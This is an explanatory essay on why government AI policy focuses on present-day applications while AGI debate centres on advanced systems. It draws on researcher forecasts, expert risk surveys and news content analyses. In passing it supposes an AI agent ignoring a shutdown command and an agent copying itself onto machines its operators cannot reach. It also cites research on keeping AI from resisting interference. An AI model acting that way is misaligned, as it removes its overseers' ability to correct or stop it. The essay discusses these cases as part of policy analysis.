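# The gap between discussion of artificial general intelligence and government AI policy

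## What the two agendas are and how they came apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers, AI companies and parts of the press have argued for years about when it will arrive, what good it would do and whether people could keep control of it. By the usual account, governments focus mostly on other AI questions, such as how hospitals should use diagnostic software, what employers owe to job applicants screened by a program, and how to get small firms to adopt the technology. Some critics of this gap think officials are ignoring the largest danger in the field, while others think that talk about future machines draws attention away from harms that people suffer now.

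### A warning and a rule

AGI discussion is talk in research, companies and the media about the arrival, benefits and dangers of AGI. Some participants expect AGI in two years, others in a century. A typical example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Their concerns range from economic obsolescence to loss of control and human extinction. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called superintelligence "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade".

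Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term more strictly, only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, compared the definitions in the literature and found that some writers count any loss of reliable oversight. So people can disagree about whether an agent ignoring a shutdown command counts as loss of control. Existential risk is a narrower idea, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

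The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in Illinois in January 2020, is an example of application-focused policy, or policy about particular uses of AI such as hiring, credit, health care or policing. Under the Act, an employer who wants software to analyse recorded job interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the software works and what traits it assesses, and obtain their consent. Application-focused policy addresses present harms, the damage AI systems already cause, including discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and harm to children. Lawyers would call the Act a use-based rule because what the employer does with the software triggers the duty, however powerful the software is.

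A capability-based rule instead places the duty on whoever builds a sufficiently powerful model, and it applies before anyone has used the model for hiring or anything else. Because power is hard to measure, lawmakers often use the amount of computing that went into training as a proxy. These rules target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a group that changes constantly.

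AGI is the least settled of these terms. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It proposes giving AI systems the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people and scoring them from 0 to 100%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a more capable system, one that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use a keyboard and the internet as a remote worker would. Two 2026 papers object to such definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes the more basic objection that human cognition is not general in the first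 place.

A law that imposed duties from the first AGI onward would need a test for AGI, and a test that required matching a well-educated adult would start those duties earlier than one that required matching a Nobel laureate. If the sceptics about definition are right, no defensible test exists. That is probably one reason why lawmakers who want to regulate powerful models use a numerical threshold, such as an amount of training compute, and leave out the word AGI.

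### The first national strategies

In October 2016 the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it concerns applications: self-driving cars and drones, jobs, fairness in criminal justice, cybersecurity, and weapons. The report also defines AGI and describes the fear that super-intelligent machines might escape human control. The council's committee judged AGI to be at least decades away, and the covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The committee concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

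Apart from the expected date, the committee reasoned that government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. If that is right, a gap between AGI discussion and policy does very little harm. The argument is only partly convincing. Better computer security would help against a dangerous future system as well as against today's criminals, but a consent form for video interviews would probably not help control a machine that resists being switched off. The argument also assumes that government will have enough time to build capacity on small problems before large ones arrive.

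The White House had received 161 responses to its request for public comments. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, shows how much the advice differed. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed research topics that included "interruptibility", or how to keep an algorithm from having a reason to resist human interference. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Officials had also asked researchers how a government would recognise that AGI was approaching. One answer was that a single system would gradually take on broader and less structured tasks. The example was a housecleaning robot, but a general-purpose chatbot fits the description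 better.

Other governments followed. Canada announced a national AI strategy in 2017, and China published a development plan the same year. In 2019 the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted AI principles on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 devoted pages to business adoption, copyright, the health service and net zero. Near the end, the government went further than the American committee and said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. (Non-aligned means, roughly, pursuing goals that people did not intend.) The strategy then listed ten actions under the heading of governing AI effectively. Two dealt with long-term or catastrophic risk, committing the government to coordinate the assessment of such risks and to work with researchers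 on how to prevent them. The rest covered matters such as technical standards and algorithmic transparency.

Both documents mention AGI but give it a minor role, so the simplest explanation of the gap, that officials had never heard of AGI, does not hold for either.

### Two research communities

Researchers had divided along similar lines. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the factions "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the possibility of radically transformative AI later on.

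In Baum's history, the futurists came first. Early AI researchers expected human-level machines soon, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design better machines. When the predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow tasks, and many researchers came to see talk of thinking machines as a threat to their respectability. The dispute revived in the 2010s because deep learning began to work, which made both everyday applications and human-level machines look more plausible, and because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the predictions a sober philosophical treatment. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, responded in the *New York Times* in 2016 that worrying about superintelligence distracted from sexism and racism in systems already in use. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared it to worrying about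 overpopulation on Mars.

Many futurists start from the ethical premise that future lives count as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, and they focus on AI because it might affect all of those lives. Presentists start with existing AI and ask how it affects people. Baum pointed out the irony that the principle of equality that leads futurists to pass over racial bias in sentencing software is the same one that makes racial bias wrong. Futurist work such as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) set out criteria for governing a technology that the paper itself called speculative, while presentists documented discrimination in software that courts and employers had already bought.

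"Near-term" and "long-term" became the standard labels for this divide. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, used them in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). Near-term concerns were immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, while long-term concerns were less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They thought the apparent disconnect was a mistake, because policies and collaborations set up now could shape what happens with advanced AI, and people working on current problems could use long-term researchers' forecasting. Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), gave technical examples of shared ground, such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), wrote of an "alleged gulf" and proposed that the camps agree on policies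 without first agreeing on reasons.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a legislator could reasonably think of AI as a collection of separate products, each with its own use and regulator. ChatGPT was a single system that could write a cover letter, a computer program or a phishing email, and hundreds of millions of people soon tried it.

Two public letters in 2023 took the argument about advanced AI beyond the research world. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The companies did not pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.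 The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Governments could no longer dismiss the worry as philosophy or science fiction, because the people building the systems had endorsed it. Their signatures were not evidence that the danger was real, though, and some critics suspected a sales pitch.

That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration singled out safety risks at the "frontier" of AI but also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, so it covered both agendas. The two have since separated again in at least one place, the scientific assessment that world leaders commissioned at Bletchley. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drops bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Other bodies,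 including a United Nations scientific panel, are to cover the broader concerns. The second edition still has chapters on scams and jobs, neither of which is a distant problem.

### Four questions inside two labels

A chapter on scams in a report about the frontier looks odd only if "near-term" and "long-term" each name one thing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that they do not. The labels merge four questions:

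- Capabilities: does the concern involve today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: do the effects come soon, or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

Each is a matter of degree, and writers switch between them without noticing. One guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. This switching has confused debates. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the dispute was about whether work on the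 problem today is important and feasible, which a survey about dates cannot settle.

Some problems also fit neither label neatly. Hiring software is present technology, but if it shuts the same groups out of work for decades, its effects are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such lasting consequences of current systems.

An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) that can break into computer networks is an even harder case. Its capabilities make it a present-day concern, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system with frontier-level skill in cyber offence. But the same passage recommends continuous monitoring because such systems could eventually power fully autonomous attackers, which is a concern about more advanced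 AI.

The timing of its impacts varies just as much. A theft of patient records hurts people within days, while an agent that copied itself onto machines its operators could not reach might cause trouble for years.

Some harms are more certain than others. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks, so intrusion is a familiar problem. It is much less clear whether an AI agent would use the same skill against the people running it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes regulators as being in this position, with incomplete information and a possible harm far greater than the burden of precaution. The harms range in severity from one company's ransom payment to a failed power grid to loss of control.

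Government offices still have to classify the agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would treat it as a security problem. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, so it could also treat the agent as a loss-of-control problem. An observer counting "long-term" policies might find some in South Korea and none in the United States, even though both governments had people studying the same software.

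The divide is still real, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not claim otherwise. Two clusters formed because concerns about advanced systems tend to be more speculative and more extreme. But the labels are poorly suited to sorting government documents. A reader can usually tell from a document's text whether it regulates a use of AI or the power of a model.

"Long-term" is also a poor label now because many people no longer think AGI is far off. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) wrote that superintelligent computers might be "decades or centuries away", but in 2018 Baum allowed that "what is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI." In 2026, according to quotations collected by Glenn Lockwood, Amodei expected AI able to do most or all jobs in "much less than 5 years", with up to five more before it spread through workplaces. OpenAI has described systems that solve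 the hardest problems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. Amodei's company and OpenAI both have products to sell, and expectations vary widely. Fortune (2025) reported estimates for superintelligence from the late 2020s to much later, along with doubts that current technology can get there at all. Still, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Reconciliation Between Factions* defines near-term AI as anything that exists or that developers could build "within a small number of years". By that definition, someone who worries about AGI and shares Amodei's forecast is worried about near-term AI.

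It also removes one of the two reasons for the position the American committee took in 2016. If AGI could come within a few years, an official cannot set it aside as too distant, and has to argue instead that the right policies would be the same anyway.

Whether officials have changed course is a separate matter that depends on three questions. The first is how large the gap is between AGI discussion and the policy agenda, meaning the problems to which officials give time, money or legal text. Much of the evidence on this comes from content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories to count and compare topics. The second is what causes the gap, which could be disbelief, the ordinary habits of government, or something else. The third is how the gap affects policy. A government that talks only about jobs and fraud might still pass a law that restrains the most powerful models,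 and talk of extinction might not lead to any law.

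## What surveys show about researchers' expectations and worries

*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025), published on the website Tech Policy Press in March 2025, argued that policymakers were trusting companies' promises of AGI although most scientists in the field had doubts. The gap is usually described the other way round, with researchers warning about AGI and governments failing to listen. If Salvaggio is right, an official who sets AGI aside and works on hiring software is acting in line with most researchers' views.

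### The survey behind the claim

Salvaggio relied on two figures from a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 77% would rather prioritize systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly.

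Neither figure shows when researchers expect AGI. The 76% answered a question about method, and a researcher can doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will be enough while expecting someone to find the missing idea in five years. The conclusion that AGI is "not imminent" follows only if no such idea is coming soon. Salvaggio did offer a reason for thinking so, the limitations of transformers (the design behind most current language models), but the respondents may have had other reasons for their answers. The 77% figure is even weaker evidence about timing, since someone who expected AGI next year might have more reason to want a careful balance of risk and benefit.

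Salvaggio also objected that nobody agrees on what AGI is. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that it is any system able to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000, which is very different from Amodei's Nobel-level standard. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the 76% figure, since respondents with such different systems in mind could give the same answer for different reasons.

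The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% is probably a share of the people who chose AGI, not of all 475. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current AI approaches" refers to the approaches of that time.

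The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives Salvaggio better support. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 74% said hype was driving the direction of research. About a third of respondents chose this topic themselves, which the chapter gives as a limitation. The results are still direct evidence that many academics thought public discussion overstated the state of the science.

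### How the milestone changes the date

Other surveys have asked for dates directly. In one from late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues forecast much the same achievement, described in two ways. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It did not give the same chance of machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years closer since a similar survey one year earlier.

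The newest large forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel, which began work in June 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or did very well in a later public one. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, using a much stricter definition than most. The system has to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as the human.

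In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is easy to misquote. Multiplying the answers to the two questions gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with even odds some time in the later 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Panellists were also predicting their own panel's verdict on whether AGI exists, and experts can still disagree about that long after a system has started to change the economy.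 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, had earlier made an error in reporting a question framed in this way, and the institute revised the report after commenters found it.

The same people gave much earlier dates for an easier milestone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks and then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected a model to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. For the end of 2026, the panel's median forecasts were between three and three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the year-end forecasts.

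AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, tracks the "Automated Coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Such a system could exist while nurses, lawyers and teachers worked much as before, and it would fall far short of AGI by the institute's definition.

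The size of AI's effects may matter more for policy than the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI would rank in historical importance by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. Together, these give about a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, ten years before the experts' median date for AGI. A finance ministry that shared this view would have reason to plan for large effects even if it thought AGI would never arrive.

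These opinions also change over time. Over nine months, experts who answered both times raised their average rating on the ten-level scale by 0.20, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Individuals' views change more. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier again in early 2026. A law that takes three years to pass can't keep up with forecasts that change this often.

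### Which risks the specialists rank highest

The most detailed survey of experts' worries about AI is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It asked 272 experts from 37 countries what could go wrong within five years, rather than when AGI would arrive, and gave them a list of 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

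The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other participants' answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Participants did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

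Without new safeguards, these five risks came out as the most severe:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
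| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether a criminal uses them or the system itself goes wrong. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The severity scores are so close that their order in the table means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, although most of their intervals also overlap.

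Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which Saeri and colleagues had raised from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts' percentages are averages over people who disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, so a figure of 21% can come from a few very worried experts and many calmer ones. One participant doubted that any existing AI tool was advanced enough to form goals of its own. Others thought the danger from AI systems with their own goals was unlikely but potentially sudden and catastrophic.

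Pragmatic safeguards lowered every estimate, but five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and inequality and power centralisation were each at 11%. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals fell by about eight points to 9%. The five risks span both agendas. Labour and environment ministries routinely deal with unemployment and energy use, while capability-based rules are meant to catch dangerous capabilities. The same specialists rated all of these risks as serious within five years.

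Each participant chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Participants agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies, along with developers of general-purpose AI, as highly or primarily responsible. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) later compared the panel's ratings with 684 federal documents.

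The academics in the AAAI survey named more familiar concerns. Among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety (probably about 160 people, judging from the published percentages), 75% named misinformation as a pressing challenge, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The report describes these as ethical challenges, and a question about ethics probably makes people think of privacy more readily than bioweapons. A small majority, 56%, wanted better coordination between researchers concerned with short-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones.

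### Who answers

Pollsters can correct for who replies if they know the makeup of the whole population. Anthropic, for instance, surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US census. There is no census of AI researchers, and it is not obvious who would belong in one. Both a robotics professor and a lawyer who drafts safety standards could arguably be counted.

Participants in the MIT survey needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or three substantial publications on AI risk. The team or their colleagues invited 826 people directly, of whom 163 took part. The other participants came through a public form and professional networks. Twelve participants worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who spend their careers on a danger, and then volunteer to answer questions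 about it, are likely to be more worried than their peers. Letting experts rate only their own subjects made the answers better informed but probably strengthened this effect. It also left some groups small, with only 34 people claiming expertise in environmental harm.

The AAAI survey may be biased in the opposite direction. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules. Most recent commercial progress, however, has come from systems that learn patterns from data. The survey can't show whether researchers trained in the older symbolic tradition see real weaknesses in these systems that enthusiasts miss, or are slow to credit a method that isn't theirs.

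Forecasts from AI companies, such as Amodei's, are at the other end of the range. Company staff see new systems early, which could make them better judges of the pace of progress. They also have a financial interest in the answer, and they are self-selected. Salvaggio described a filter that separates "believers from unbelievers", since few people train to build something they think is impossible.

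Superforecasters are a useful check on experts because they are selected for their accuracy, whatever their field. In earlier long-range forecasting studies, specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did, possibly because of insiders' enthusiasm. That explanation does not fit the 2026 AGI forecasts well, because the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts'. But the superforecasters' record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve fairly quickly, and nobody has a track record on AGI.

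Researchers who expect AGI do not necessarily fear it. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% favoured it. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want fast development and to see more benefit than risk. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. An official who shared the researchers' expectations might well conclude that the country should develop AI faster.

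### Whether there is one view to follow

Researchers do not agree on when AGI will arrive, so governments have no single view to adopt or ignore. A politician could accurately cite the institute's panel to say either that experts expect AGI around the middle of the century or that they see a real chance of it within 13 years. Salvaggio's headline was a defensible guess about academic opinion in March 2025, but the survey had not included the question. The popular opposing claim, that researchers know AGI is close and governments won't listen, relies on the forecasts of a few company leaders, which do not represent the view of the whole field.

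There is more agreement on the risks, at least among specialists. They expect several kinds of serious harm at once and think governments share the main responsibility for preventing them. A government could act on that judgement without taking a position on AGI, since every risk on the MIT list had a 2030 deadline.

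## What counts of news coverage show

Most people learn what AI researchers think from the news, and a common complaint is that the news dwells on the end of the world. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, dystopian depictions of AI have "far outweighed" utopian ones. On the American right, the Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* makes a similar complaint. In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write more mildly that prominent scientists win considerable legitimacy and media attention for warnings about existential risk.

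If artificial general intelligence dominates news coverage of AI, as critics complain, governments that concentrate on jobs and fraud are passing over the main subject of that coverage. Otherwise, governments and newspapers have much the same priorities. A 2018 study of British media had already given some reason to doubt the complaint. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the AI articles in the study were tied to industry products or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

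### From 1.2 million links to 16,312 articles

The broadest test of the complaint is a content analysis of news from 27 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles containing any of 41 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "deepfake" and "driverless car". The search returned 1,218,058 links from January 2022 to October 2024. The team then cut the collection down in stages:

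- Keeping only national news outlets, which removed company blogs, left 235,636 links.
- Keeping only outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had placed on a left-right scale left 163,314.
- Downloading the text failed for about three quarters of these because of paywalls and dead links. That left 42,853 articles.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classified each article by whether it described any effect of AI on people or society. The model then wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm it found, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

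To sort the summaries by type of harm, two members of the team labelled 1,060 of them by hand. They started from a list of AI risks that other researchers had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The list had no categories for human extinction or environmental damage, so the team added both. The two people's labels agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). GPT-4o labelled the same summaries, and the team compared its labels with their own before using it on the rest.

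GPT-4o's average score across all the categories was a mediocre 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. It did much better on existential risks, scoring 0.84. It found about 36 of the 38 summaries that Allaham and colleagues had labelled as existential risks, but wrongly added about 12 others, so the study may slightly overstate existential coverage. The model did poorly on some other categories, such as concentration of power, and almost never identified the summaries that the researchers thought described no harm. They therefore reported results only for the six groups of risks where the model identified at least 70% of the cases they had labelled.

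The published instructions to the model define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, which looks like a copying error. The model still labelled most cases of existential threats correctly, probably by using the category's name instead of the definition.

### Extinction in one harm article out of 14

These are the shares of the 16,312 harm articles that mentioned each group of risks. They add up to more than 100% because an article can report several harms.

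| Risks | Share of harm articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance on AI, mental health |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Child abuse images, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.24% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Energy and water use |

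About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, under 3% of all 42,853. A single sentence was enough for an article to count, so articles mainly about extinction must have been rarer. Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of the harm articles, three and a half times as many as existential risk.

By these figures, the press gave extinction some attention but was not preoccupied with it. Existential risk got nearly as much coverage as child abuse images, hate speech and other harmful content combined, and almost four times as much as environmental damage. Privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) each got more coverage than existential risk, but less than twice as much. Journalists wrote a great deal about a few present harms, especially jobs and deception, and very little about others.

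The pattern varied only modestly by region. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of harm articles in Europe, a similar share in the Middle East, and 6.7% in North America. The share was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The share for existential risks reached 23.1% in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample included so few of their articles that this could mean three out of 13.

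The sample has gaps that could matter more than the model's errors. It includes only English-language articles, so an Indian or German newspaper counts only if it publishes in English. Latin America is missing, and 43% of the articles come from the United States. The count also gives a front-page story in a national newspaper the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone read.

A count of harms is also a poor measure of how much the news covers AGI itself. The table would not include, for example, an interview in which a chief executive promised that AGI would cure cancer.

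### News compared with academic papers

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) ran a similar analysis in July 2025 on 12,385 harm articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o matched the human labels much better this time, scoring 0.90. But the articles came from the same database and the same months, so the two samples probably overlap a good deal, and the second analysis is weak independent confirmation of the first.

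The team took its categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. None of the seven categories covers only extinction. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 14% of articles in Australia, the lowest share, and 21% in Israel, the highest. This category includes both AIs that pursue their own goals and chatbots whose safeguards break easily, so these figures don't measure coverage of extinction alone. In the United States, left-leaning outlets' articles in this category were mostly about unreliable systems, while right-leaning outlets wrote about mass harm and human extinction.

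Other categories also group together articles that disagree. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of harm articles in right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those in left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets complained of bias against conservatives, or of an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning ones described mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and a pregnant woman arrested after a false facial recognition match. Politicians who read different outlets might all put "AI bias" on the agenda but want opposite laws.

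The repository records which risks each of its source papers mentions, so Allaham and colleagues could compare those papers with the news. Misuse by malicious actors was the third most common category in the papers, appearing in 71% of them, and the second most common in the news. Misinformation was the least common of the seven categories in the papers, at 46%. It ranks fifth in the news when the six countries' figures are added up, only seven articles behind system safety. Allaham and colleagues concluded that researchers often focus on technical failures, and journalists on harms that people can see around them.

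That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is only weak evidence for it. The differences in rank are small, and the percentages can't be compared directly, because a paper that classifies AI risks tries to list them all, while a news article usually reports one or two. Misinformation, for example, appeared in 46% of the papers and about 19% of the articles, but ranked higher in the news. The most common news category, socioeconomic and environmental harm, also combines unemployment with races between AI developers and the concentration of power. Experts in the MIT survey rated the last two among the most severe risks. The priorities of journalists and risk specialists may therefore be more similar than the category names suggest.

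### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Averages over three years can hide a change in coverage after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India.

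Their method identifies "frames", which are standard situations with standard roles. A sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images contains a warning frame, with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. Software marked the frames in every sentence that mentioned AI, and the researchers selected the frames connected with danger, such as warnings, risks, weapons and theft.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures overstate how often journalists described AI as dangerous, because a story about police using AI to catch a thief would also count. The researchers therefore read 400 of the sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after.

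Coverage did become more alarmed, as the complaint about the press implies, but much of the increase came from fraud and other abuse, such as cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails. The share of danger sentences that described a vague threat with no stated cause also roughly doubled, to nearly 30%.

AGI's share of AI coverage, by contrast, stayed about the same. Ryazanov and colleagues found AGI in 15 articles before the release and 100 afterwards, about 1.9% of the total in both periods. AI coverage as a whole grew more than sixfold, from 132 articles a month to 842. People who read the news in general would therefore have seen AGI far more often and could easily have concluded that journalists had become fixated on it, even though an article about AI was no more likely than before to mention it.

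The exact growth rate is uncertain because the team found its articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. The collection stopped on 31 May 2023, so it covers the pause letter of March 2023 but almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement that May.

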